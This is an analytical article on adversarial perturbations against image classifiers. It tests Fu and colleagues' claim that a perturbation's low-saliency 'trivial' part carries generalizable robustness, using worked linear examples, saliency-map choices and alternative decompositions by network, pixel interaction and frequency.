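# Whether adversarial perturbations contain a robust component that generalizes

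## Adversarial perturbations and the claim about their two parts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, though people can still recognise what the image shows. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), two groups independently worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks in 2013, and many papers on attacks and defences have followed. In *Invariance-powered Trustworthy Defense via Remove Then Restore*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed that a perturbation has a salient part, on the pixels that matter most to the classifier's output, and a trivial part, on all the others. They argue that the salient part causes the wrong label, while the trivial part provides robustness that carries over from one attack to another. The claim is hard to judge because "trivial part" and "robustness" can each mean more than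 one thing.

### The attacker's problem

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, which programmers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns these numbers into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The label the network assigns is the class with the highest probability.

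The loss measures a network's error during training. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This is about 0.01 when the probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number changes. Someone training a network uses the gradient with respect to its parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image's pixels to change them so that the loss rises.

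Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The perturbation is δ, the adversarial image is x + δ, and ε is the limit on the size of δ. In this form the attack is untargeted, because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t and looks for a δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, t) small. Each targeted perturbation is therefore associated with a second label, t, as well as the true label y.

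Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual measures of a perturbation's size. The L0 size is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 size is the Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it applies equally to every pixel and allows any number of them to change. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Fu and colleagues used this limit for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey on black, they allowed 0.3, or about 76 steps, which visibly changes the image but leaves the digit legible.

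Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, so adding δ changes it by w·δ. If the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. This effect grows with n, while the L-infinity size of δ stays at ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total change is 3,072 times the change from moving one value with an average-sized weight by ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero and the small changes cancel. Since the damage in a linear model is a sum over pixels, we can ask which pixels contribute most of it. Deep networks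 are only roughly linear, so the question has a less exact answer for them.

Four attacks come up often. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the linear method to a real network in one step: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps like this, usually from a random starting point, and after each step brings the result back within the limit.

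The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), rather than maximising the loss for a perturbation of fixed size. The penalty f is zero or below exactly when the network outputs the target class, and a search finds a constant c just large enough for the attack to succeed.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. Croce and Hein combined different attacks because PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to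 zero, and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial example. In tests on more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but a couple of cases.

Fu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gives an idea of the attacks' relative strengths. It correctly labelled 88.89% of test images when they were clean, 12.62% after FGSM, 1.37% after PGD and none after AutoAttack.

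An image has many adversarial perturbations of roughly equal strength, with little in common pixel by pixel. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the limit, at angles close to 90 degrees. If all attacks share something, it is probably not a pattern of values in δ.

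### Robust and non-robust features

The vocabulary for what a perturbation might carry comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

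E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

The average E runs over images x and their true labels y. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the agreement survives the worst perturbation that the limit allows on each image:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

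A linear feature can be useful without being robust. If f(x) is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity limit of ε lowers y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Take two features, each with a usefulness of 0.5, and a limit of 8/255. If the absolute weights of the first add up to 5, its worst-case usefulness is still about 0.34, so it is robust. If those of the second add up to 40, its worst-case usefulness is about −0.75, which means that under attack it points to the wrong class. At a limit of 1/255, the second feature would also count as robust. Robustness in this sense depends on the data distribution and the set of allowed perturbations.

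The term "robust" also applies to features, which are functions of an image. A perturbation δ is a list of pixel changes, and so is any part of it. The definitions therefore do not yet cover a "robust" part of δ, and the word needs a definition for that use.

A perturbation also doesn't have to work through features of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish perturbations that add or remove predictive features from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots of one particular trained network. A bug fools the network it was made for but contains no information about any class that another network could use.

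### What Fu and colleagues claimed

Fu and colleagues draw on targeted cancer therapy and compare an adversarial image to a mostly healthy body with local lesions. To find the equivalent of the lesions, they use a saliency map, which scores each pixel based on the gradient of the predicted probability, and put the pixels above a threshold in the salient part. Their abstract says that the trivial attack "unexpectedly provides trustworthy evidence for obtaining generalizable robustness", and their conclusion says that "the trivial component shows generalizable robustness". They also describe the trivial components as attack-invariant, meaning common to the images that different attacks produce, but concede that these components "lack discrimination", meaning that they retain too little of the content that identifies the class.

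"Generalizable" here means generalizing across attacks. Fu and colleagues trained their defence on FGSM and PGD, then also tested it on AutoAttack and CW, which they count as unknown attacks. In machine learning, the word more often refers to performance on new data, and in work on adversarial examples it can also refer to performance on other networks. Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others.

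The meaning of "trivial component" also changes. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues add the trivial part of δ to the clean image. In another, and in the defence itself, they set the salient pixels of the adversarial image to zero and keep the rest. The remaining pixels contain the clean image plus the trivial part of δ. This change is understandable, since a defender receives only x + δ and doesn't have the clean image to subtract. But it leaves the claim open to three readings.

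### Three readings of the claim

The most modest claim is that the trivial part is harmless, meaning that the classifier still gives the true label when only that part is added to the clean image. Fu and colleagues tested this with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But harmlessness is weak evidence about what the part contains. Random noise within the same limit is usually harmless too, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave, and nobody would say that noise has a robust component.

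The claim can also be read as saying that the masked image still shows its true class, whichever attack produced it. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 1 that three attacks made the classifier label as a 5, a 4 and a 2. With the salient pixels set to zero, the classifier again gave the true label a probability of between 48% and 62%. A defence needs this recovery, but the masked image keeps the clean content of every pixel outside the mask, so the correct answer may come entirely from that content rather than from the perturbation.

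The strongest reading is that the perturbation δ itself, or its trivial part, carries a signal from which other models can learn a class. The evidence for this comes from other work, mainly by Ilyas and colleagues, and it concerns the attacker's target class rather than the image's true class. They used targeted attacks to push each image towards a class t and labelled the result t. A new network trained on those images alone correctly classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They argue that the robust features of each training image still indicate its true class y, which is why people still recognise it, while some of its non-robust features now indicate t. The network therefore learned the target class from features of the perturbations that are brittle by definition.

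So the first two readings concern the true class and the signal reading concerns the target class, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. The readings also compete to some extent, because a trivial part that pointed clearly to t would tend to move the classifier towards t, and so would not be harmless. The trivial part could still be harmless and carry a signal for t if that signal were weak. Usefulness is an average over the data, so a new network could learn something from tens of thousands of training images containing a pattern too faint to flip the label of any single image. The result of Ilyas and colleagues does not settle whether the trivial part contains such a pattern, because they trained on whole perturbations and never on the trivial part alone.

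### What each test can decide

The claim depends on the rule used to split a perturbation into two parts, since a different rule gives a different trivial part. Once the rule is fixed, five tests bear on the claim, ordered from least to most demanding.

Classifying the clean image with the trivial part added shows whether that part is harmless to the network under attack. Showing more than that requires a comparison with noise of equal size on the same pixels.

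Testing the defence means checking whether the true class can still be recovered from the masked image. The result depends heavily on the choice of attack. NIST notes that past defences have looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and it calls for testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence fails against such an attack, that counts against the masked-image reading, but if it survives, that shows the whole system works, which may be due to the network that repairs the image rather than to the trivial pixels.

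The most direct way to check whether the perturbation δ is informative is to train a new model only on perturbed images with target labels, then test it on clean images. Testing the claim about the two parts would require repeating this experiment with the trivial part alone.

A perturbation transfers when it is made against one model and also changes another model's prediction. Transfer helps distinguish features of the data from adversarial bugs, but it is awkward evidence for Fu and colleagues' claim, because a trivial part that transferred would harm the second model.

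The last test is to attack the model trained on perturbations. If it classifies clean images well but fails under PGD, the signal it learned was real and generalized to new data but was not robust. Only a model that was trained on the trivial part alone and stayed accurate under attack would justify attributing "generalizable robustness" to the perturbation itself.

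## Splitting a perturbation by pixel importance

Fu and colleagues use four short formulas to separate salient from trivial pixels. The formulas leave open some details that affect which pixels end up in the trivial part, and one combination of choices swaps the salient and trivial parts.

### The procedure

The starting point is an adversarial image, x_adv = x + δ, and the classifier under attack.

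1. Compute the saliency map S = ∂P(x_adv)/∂x_adv, where P is the "prediction probability". Each entry is the rate at which P rises as one pixel gets brighter.
2. Set the threshold τ = α · mean(S), with α = 1.5.
3. Form the salient mask M_s, which is 1 at every pixel where S ≥ τ and 0 elsewhere, and the trivial mask M_t = 1 − M_s.
4. Multiply by a mask, pixel by pixel, to keep one set of pixels and set the others to zero.

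The idea behind the map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which used the gradient to rank pixels by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is close to linear in a small neighbourhood of any one image, and the gradient there serves as the weights. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient affects the score a lot, so these pixels are a natural place to look for an attack's effect.

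But the formulas for the map and the masks don't include δ. A pixel's contribution to the change in the output is roughly its gradient times the change in its value, and the map contains only the gradient. If an attack altered a single pixel, the rule could still label many untouched pixels as salient. It finds where the classifier is sensitive, which is not always where the attack changed the image. This also weakens the comparison with local lesions. FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, so an FGSM perturbation covers practically the whole image, and only its effect can be local.

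Fu and colleagues justify setting α to 1.5 by showing that, among values from 0.9 to 2, it made the trivial component most robust under both PGD and CW on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is an ordinary way to tune a defence, but it is weaker evidence about perturbations, because they set the boundary of the trivial component where that component looks best. The comparison also used CW, which is one of the two attacks they count as unknown to their defence.

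### Adding part of the perturbation, or removing pixels

In terms of the masks, Fu and colleagues' opening experiment uses the images x + M_s·δ and x + M_t·δ, while their method uses the masked image M_t·x_adv. Writing out the terms shows how the two images that keep the trivial part are related:

x + M_t·δ = M_t·x + M_t·δ + M_s·x

M_t·x_adv = M_t·x + M_t·δ

Both images contain the same trivial part of δ. They differ by M_s·x, the clean content of the salient pixels, which the masked image lacks.

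Adding a part of δ to the clean image measures how much damage that part does by itself, with all the evidence for the true class present. Classifying the masked image measures whether the remaining pixels hold enough evidence for the true class to outweigh the perturbation left on them. The trivial part of δ may not affect this result, because M_t·x may be enough for a correct classification and the missing content may cause an incorrect one. Fu and colleagues note that the salient pixels in CIFAR images cluster on the object, which is why their defence adds a generator to fill in the removed pixels.

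The handwritten 1 example includes the clean digit as a control. The classifier gave the clean digit a probability of 99.6% before masking and 90.3% after, compared with at most 62% for the masked images of the three attacked versions. So the clean content outside the mask was enough for a confident answer, and the images that also contained a trivial part of δ scored lower. The masks differ from image to image, so the gap does not measure the effect of the trivial part exactly, but it gives no evidence that the trivial part helped.

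The effect of removing a pixel by setting it to zero also depends on what zero represents. In MNIST, zero is the black of the background, so zeroing a salient background pixel restores its clean value exactly, while zeroing a pixel on the pen stroke makes a hole in the digit. In a colour photograph, zeroing a pixel usually adds a black dot. If the software first subtracts the average image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, zero means the average colour instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring input features, call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average image. They also warn that an image with zeroed pixels is usually unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it is an extrapolation. A drop in confidence may therefore reflect the strangeness of the image as well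 as the loss of information.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class. If the salient pixels trace the outline of an object, blanking them leaves a silhouette, and a network trained on masked images could learn to infer the true class from it with little help from the values of the trivial pixels.

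### An example with eight pixels

A small linear classifier makes it possible to follow the split exactly. Its score is a weighted sum of eight pixel values with no constant term, and a positive score is correct. The weights are

w = (4, −3, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

and the clean image has a score of 0.5. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. The absolute weights add up to 10, so the score falls by 1.0, to −0.5, and the classifier is wrong.

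The gradient of the score is w at both the clean and the adversarial image. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is w times a common factor, which also multiplies the threshold and so does not affect the masks.

The mean saliency, computed from the absolute values of the weights, is 10/8 = 1.25 and the threshold is 1.875, so the pixels with weights 4 and −3 are salient. Adding only their part of δ to the clean image lowers the score by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, to −0.2, and the image is misclassified. Adding only the part on the other six pixels lowers the score by 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3, to 0.2, and the image is still classified correctly.

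Fu and colleagues report this same pattern, in which the salient part causes the error and the trivial part leaves the prediction intact. Yet all six trivial pixels push towards the error, so none of them is protective. They seem harmless only because their combined effect of 0.3 is less than the clean image's margin of 0.5.

More generally, let the clean score be m, let the whole attack lower it by D, and let t be the trivial part's share of that effect. In a linear model the pattern appears exactly when

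t·D < m < (1 − t)·D

Here t = 0.3 and D = 1, so the pattern appears for clean scores between 0.3 and 0.7. An image with a clean score of 0.2 would be misclassified after either part alone, while one with a score of 0.8 would be misclassified only when both are present. Doubling ε to 0.2 would make the same six pixels lower the score by 0.6, so the trivial part would no longer be harmless to the original image.

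The published formula keeps the signs of the weights. The weights then add up to 2, their mean is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.375. Five pixels are now salient: the one with weight 4 and the four with weight 0.5. The pixel with weight −3 counts as trivial, although it is the second most influential of the eight. The salient part lowers the score by 0.6 and the trivial part by 0.4, which gives scores of −0.1 and 0.1. The pattern is the same as before, but the trivial part is a different set of pixels.

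That calculation differentiated the probability of the correct class. If we instead differentiate the probability of the wrong class, which the classifier predicts for the adversarial image, every saliency changes sign. The saliencies are now proportional to −w, with mean −0.25 and threshold −0.375. The salient pixels are those with weights −3, −0.5 and −0.5, which were trivial before. The trivial part now does 0.6 of the damage and makes the classifier wrong by itself, while the salient part does not.

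If the attack instead has a limit on its L2 size, the most efficient perturbation of a linear model moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, so each pixel's effect on the score is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares add up to 26.5, and the two large weights account for 25 of that. To lower the score by 1.0 again, the attack moves the first pixel by about 0.15 and each weak pixel by about 0.02. With absolute saliency, the salient part has 25/26.5 of the effect, or 94%.

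| Attack | Saliency | Weights of salient pixels | Score after salient part alone | Score after trivial part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | absolute | 4, −3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| FGSM | signed, correct class | 4 and the four of 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| FGSM | signed, wrong class | −3 and the two of −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| L2 | absolute | 4, −3 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The trivial part of the perturbation looks far less harmful under the L2 attack than under FGSM, even with the same classifier, image and masks, simply because the L2 attack changes those pixels less.

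The example shows that the pattern can arise without any robust component, but the pattern is not inevitable. Suppose a linear classifier has thousands of weights that follow a bell curve around zero, so that no group of pixels stands out. With absolute saliency and α = 1.5, about 23% of the pixels are salient, and they account for about 49% of the effect of FGSM and 70% of the effect of an L2 attack. Under FGSM, the salient and trivial parts would do almost equal damage, and there would be hardly any images for which one is harmful and the other harmless. If the salient part clearly dominates in a real network under FGSM, the network's sensitivity is probably more concentrated than a bell curve, or its response is far from linear. Both are properties of the network, and neither requires the trivial part to contain anything that resists the attack.

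The same classifier shows how far the masked image can depart from this. Two clean images, A and B, both have a score of 0.5. In A, the two salient pixels contribute −0.3 and the other six contribute 0.8. In B, the salient pixels contribute 0.5 and the others nothing. Because the weights are the same, FGSM produces the same δ for both images, and absolute saliency gives the same masks. Adding the trivial part of δ to either clean image gives a score of 0.2, which is correct. In the masked images, only the six trivial pixels still count, and the attack has lowered their contribution by 0.3. Masked image A therefore has a score of 0.5 and is correct, while masked image B has a score of −0.3 and is wrong. The masked scores differ only because different pixels contribute to the two clean scores.

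### Choices that change the split

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use feature scores. Among other things, a study should state which output it differentiates, what counts as a feature, whether the scores are signed or absolute, how it combines and thresholds them, and what value replaces a missing feature. Fu and colleagues state that they compute saliency on the adversarial image, set the threshold at 1.5 times the mean and set removed pixels to zero. They do not state whose probability they differentiate or how they combine the three colour channels. Their formula does not take the absolute value of the scores, and they don't say whether that is deliberate.

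Of the works they cite for saliency maps, the two most explicit about the gradient's sign treat it in opposite ways. Simonyan and colleagues use the absolute gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, keep the sign because it shows whether raising a feature makes a class more or less likely, and treat the absolute value as the amount of influence. *A matter of attitude* (2023) describes taking the absolute value as the general practice and notes how little research there is on the sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the better choice depends on the data. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark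 ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. The case for absolute values is stronger when the goal is to find the pixels an attack exploits rather than to make a legible map, because an attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it, unless it is already black.

A signed map also makes the threshold behave oddly. In a large image the positive and negative gradients may nearly cancel, which puts the mean and the threshold close to zero. About half the pixels would then be salient, and the mask would mostly separate pixels that the attack brightened from pixels that it darkened. If the mean is negative, raising α lowers the threshold and makes more pixels salient instead of fewer. Fu and colleagues report that the masks concentrate on the object, with the trivial pixels around it, and that the salient part dominates. Both findings fit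 absolute values better. Their code may well have used absolute values, but someone who reimplements the published formula literally would get a different split.

With signed saliency, the choice of class matters just as much. Baehrens and colleagues point out that with two classes, the gradient for one is the negative of the gradient for the other, which is why the parts swapped in the eight-pixel example. Taking absolute values removes the problem for two classes but not for ten, because each of the ten has its own gradient. Fu and colleagues write that the map shows each pixel's contribution to "the final misclassification", which suggests that they use the class the network wrongly predicts. A defender would have to use that class anyway, because they don't know the true label.

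Simonyan and colleagues also used the prediction's class, but they differentiated its logit instead of its probability. With z_c for the logit of class c and P_c for its probability, the two gradients are related by

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k · ∂z_k/∂x)

where the sum runs over all classes k. The probability gradient compares class c with a weighted average of all the classes. A pixel that raises every logit equally will stand out in a logit map and vanish from a probability map. For an attack on the decision between classes, the probability is arguably the better choice. Its weakness is that it levels off when the network is almost certain, and strong attacks often make a network almost certain of the wrong label. Baehrens and colleagues note that the gradient becomes zero wherever the probability is flat. The threshold would then also be zero, and since the rule includes pixels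 whose saliency equals the threshold, it would count the whole image as salient.

Whether we compute saliency on the clean or the adversarial image can matter a lot in a deep network, though it makes no difference in a linear model. Smilkov and colleagues followed one pixel's gradient along a short line from a photograph to a copy with slight random noise. The copy looked identical to a person and the network classified every image along the line correctly, yet the gradient for each colour channel changed considerably, even relative to the largest gradient in the image. Sarpong and Commey explain why this happens in networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and changes abruptly at the borders. A small, crafted change to an image can therefore rearrange the saliency map while hardly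 affecting the prediction. An attacker who knew the splitting rule could use this to make the mask miss the pixels that cause the error.

Even without such an attacker, the choice of image used to compute the mask affects what the split can show. FGSM builds δ from the gradient at the clean image, while the mask comes from the gradient at the adversarial image, so the mask may miss pixels that the attack relied on. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack also turn one photograph into three adversarial images, each with its own saliency map and mask. The trivial part then occupies different pixels for each attack, which makes it harder to claim that all three attacks share it. An experimenter could avoid this by computing one mask from the clean image and using it for every attack. Smilkov and colleagues address unstable gradients by averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of an image, which would give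 a steadier but different mask.

MNIST images have one channel, but a CIFAR-10 pixel has separate gradients for red, green and blue. Fu and colleagues index their masks by row and column, which implies one decision per pixel, but they don't say how they combine the three gradients into one saliency. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. If the gradients at a pixel are 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, the largest absolute value is 0.9, the average absolute value is 0.6 and the plain sum is 0.2, so the choice of rule could determine whether the pixel counts as salient. Thresholding all 3,072 values separately is another option, but it could blank a pixel's red value and keep the other two, leaving a spot of false colour.

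A threshold relative to the mean also lets the number of salient pixels vary from image to image. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest. These raise the mean and push other influential pixels below the threshold. If the first weight in the eight-pixel example were 20 instead of 4, the threshold on absolute saliency would rise from 1.875 to 4.875, and the pixel with weight −3 would become trivial even though its weight is unchanged. Fu and colleagues do not report how many pixels they remove.

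With a fixed count, each trivial part covers the same number of pixels, so an experimenter can compare attacks and images, but the experimenter still has to choose that number. When Simonyan and colleagues used saliency to locate objects, they took the top 5% of pixels as foreground, which would be about 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Fu and colleagues' rule would give about 237 with the bell-curve classifier.

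## Other ways to split a perturbation

A pixel mask is one of several ways to divide δ. Researchers have also divided it by the source of its effect on a network, by how its pixels act together and by spatial frequency. Others have divided the activity inside the network instead. The "good" part would differ from method to method, and with some methods researchers have found the useful signal in a part that does harm.

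### Quirks of one network and weaknesses that many share

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights end up with slightly different weaknesses. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) used this to look for three parts in a perturbation: one due to the random starting weights (which they call noise), one due to the network's architecture, and one due to the data.

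They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. An attack on the first copy gave δ. An attack on the average of the other nine gave a second perturbation, δ_shared, in which the quirks of single copies should largely cancel. They then removed from δ everything that points along δ_shared:

δ_noise = δ − (δ · u) u, where u = δ_shared / ‖δ_shared‖

The subtracted term is the projection of δ onto δ_shared, so the remainder is perpendicular to δ_shared. To separate architecture from data, they applied the same procedure to δ_shared. Starting from the δ_shared of one architecture, they attacked copies of three other architectures to get δ_data. They then subtracted the projection of δ_shared onto δ_data from δ_shared, which left δ_arch.

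The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label a perturbation changes. With a limit of about 4/255, the rates for ResNet18 were:

| Perturbation | Attacked copy | Nine other copies | Five unseen copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| δ_shared | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| δ_noise | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |

The noise part does almost as much damage as the full δ to the network it came from, and about a third as much to other copies. The same experiment with another architecture, DenseNet121, gave 64.9% on the attacked copy and 29.6% on unseen copies.

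The architecture part is less distinct. When made from ResNet18, it fooled fresh copies of ResNet18 on 36.9% of images and fresh copies of the other three architectures on 30.3%. For GoogLeNet the gap was wider, at 44.8% against 26.2%. The ResNet18 architecture part fooled the four copies that He and colleagues had used to compute it on 52.4% of images, so much of it was still specific to those four. The data part made from ResNet18 worked well on all four architectures, fooling fresh ResNet18 copies on 54.8% of images and the others on 60.8%.

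He and colleagues treat the split as an approximation. The noise part became more specific to its own network when they subtracted 1.2 times the projection instead of the projection itself. Its fooling rate on unseen copies fell from 29.2% when they used three copies to 20.3% when they used ten. The rate doubled to 40.0% when they doubled the limit on δ.

The table's rates for δ_shared come from a full-strength attack on the nine copies, but only a short piece of δ points in that direction. He and colleagues found that δ is about 1.319 units long in the noise direction and 0.386 in the shared one. Since the two directions are perpendicular, the noise part makes up 1.319² / (1.319² + 0.386²), or about 92%, of the squared length of δ. So most of an ordinary perturbation, by size, is specific to one trained network, and the 59.5% rate does not measure how well the short shared piece would transfer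 on its own.

Neither part of this split resembles a component that is harmless and generalizes. δ_data is the best candidate, because a pattern that works on many architectures trained on the same images is more likely to reflect something in those images, and so to be informative. But it is also effective at fooling networks, which makes it harmful. The noise part looks more like what Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug, although they sort whole examples rather than parts of one.

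### Pixels that act together

The effects of the salient and trivial parts add up to the effect of δ in the eight-pixel linear classifier, but often not in a deep network. Suppose a clean image has a score of 0.5, where a positive score is correct. The salient part alone lowers the score by 0.6, the trivial part alone lowers it by 0.1, and both together lower it by 1.2. The trivial part passes the harmlessness test, since adding it to the clean image leaves a score of 0.4. But removing it from the full perturbation raises the score from −0.7 to −0.1, a change six times as large as the one it causes alone.

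The total damage is 1.2, but 0.5 of it appears only when both parts are present. Splitting the perturbation with a pixel mask gives no principled way to assign that 0.5 to either part. Two parts that do no damage alone can even form a successful attack together, so testing each part separately would miss the damage. The saliency map has a related weakness, because a gradient describes the effect of changing one pixel while all the others stay fixed.

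*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) approaches this with the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a team's reward among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. In the example, the trivial part adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The salient part's value is 0.85, and the two add up to 1.2.

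In their version, the players are the pixels of δ. The reward for a set of pixels is the target class's logit minus the true class's logit when only those pixels are perturbed. The interaction of a group is its reward as a single player minus the sum of its members' independent rewards. It is positive when the pixels reinforce each other's effects and negative when they weaken them.

The published equations do not quite match that description. They use ordinary Shapley values for the members, which already include each member's share of any cooperation. For the two parts in the example, the equations give 1.2 − (0.35 + 0.85) = 0, although the parts cooperate. Measuring each part with the other absent gives 1.2 − (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.5, which seems to be the intended quantity. Anyone repeating the work would need to check which version the code computes.

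An exact calculation would have to consider every subset of pixels, so Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled subsets and treated each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one player. They merged neighbouring blocks with strong interactions, of either sign, into groups, then merged those groups in the same way until the groups reached a set size. The resulting components did not match visual concepts. In a photograph of a girl, one component covered the neck, some hair and other regions with no obvious meaning.

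They compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial images labelled with their true class. They tested three sizes of ResNet on two sets of photographs. Between 56% and 69% of components lay mainly on the object in the normal networks, compared with between 79% and 90% in the adversarially trained ones. Because they had cropped the photographs to the object, a large share would fall on it by chance, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

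Some components mainly lowered the score of the true class, and others mainly raised the score of the target class. Adversarial training increased the share of the first kind in all six comparisons, for example from 34.9% to 55.3% for ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes. The second kind would be the natural place to look for a signal about the target class, and it made up the majority of components in the normally trained ResNet-18. However, another network may not be able to learn from a component that raises one network's score, and the method does not identify any component as robust or protective.

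In another experiment, they compared attacks with L2 and L-infinity limits. They divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid and used Shapley values to measure how much each region helped to keep the perturbation small. The two kinds of attack changed different places but relied on similar regions. The overlap was 0.68 to 0.76 for the regions' importance and 0.47 to 0.67 for the size of the changes, where 1 means identical maps. These averages, each from only ten images, suggest that the attacks share the location of the classifier's weak spots, which is closer to Fu and colleagues' salient part than to their trivial one.

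### Low and high frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are slow changes across the image, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine texture and differences between neighbouring pixels. The discrete cosine transform does much the same with cosine waves only. To split a perturbation by frequency, we transform it, keep the coefficients below some cutoff and transform back:

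δ_low = F⁻¹(M · F(δ)), δ_high = δ − δ_low

Here F is the transform and M is a mask over frequencies. The two parts sum to δ exactly, like the salient and trivial parts, but each can be non-zero at every pixel.

Splitting a perturbation by frequency would be an easy way to isolate the damage if adversarial perturbations were simply high-frequency noise. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found some support for this idea in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They showed selected CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly from their high frequencies alone, which people can barely make out, but misclassified from their low frequencies, which look almost identical to the originals. They proposed that attacks could exploit the high-frequency content that people overlook. However, when they trained networks on only one band and tested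 them on ordinary images, accuracy was 62% to 77% for the low band, depending on the cutoff, and at most 20% for the high band.

According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarial perturbations against a normally trained network have more high-frequency content than natural images do, but those against an adversarially trained network do not. Removing high frequencies from the input, as JPEG compression does, should therefore not be expected to protect a network against a worst-case attack.

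*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested attacks that used only the lowest 18% of frequency components. On ImageNet, leading defences based on adversarial training were about as vulnerable to these attacks as undefended networks, and the denoiser that had won a 2017 defence competition added no protection. The low-frequency attack was weaker than an unrestricted one against an undefended network. Its advantage against defended networks did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. The perturbations were also visible at the size limit of 16/255.

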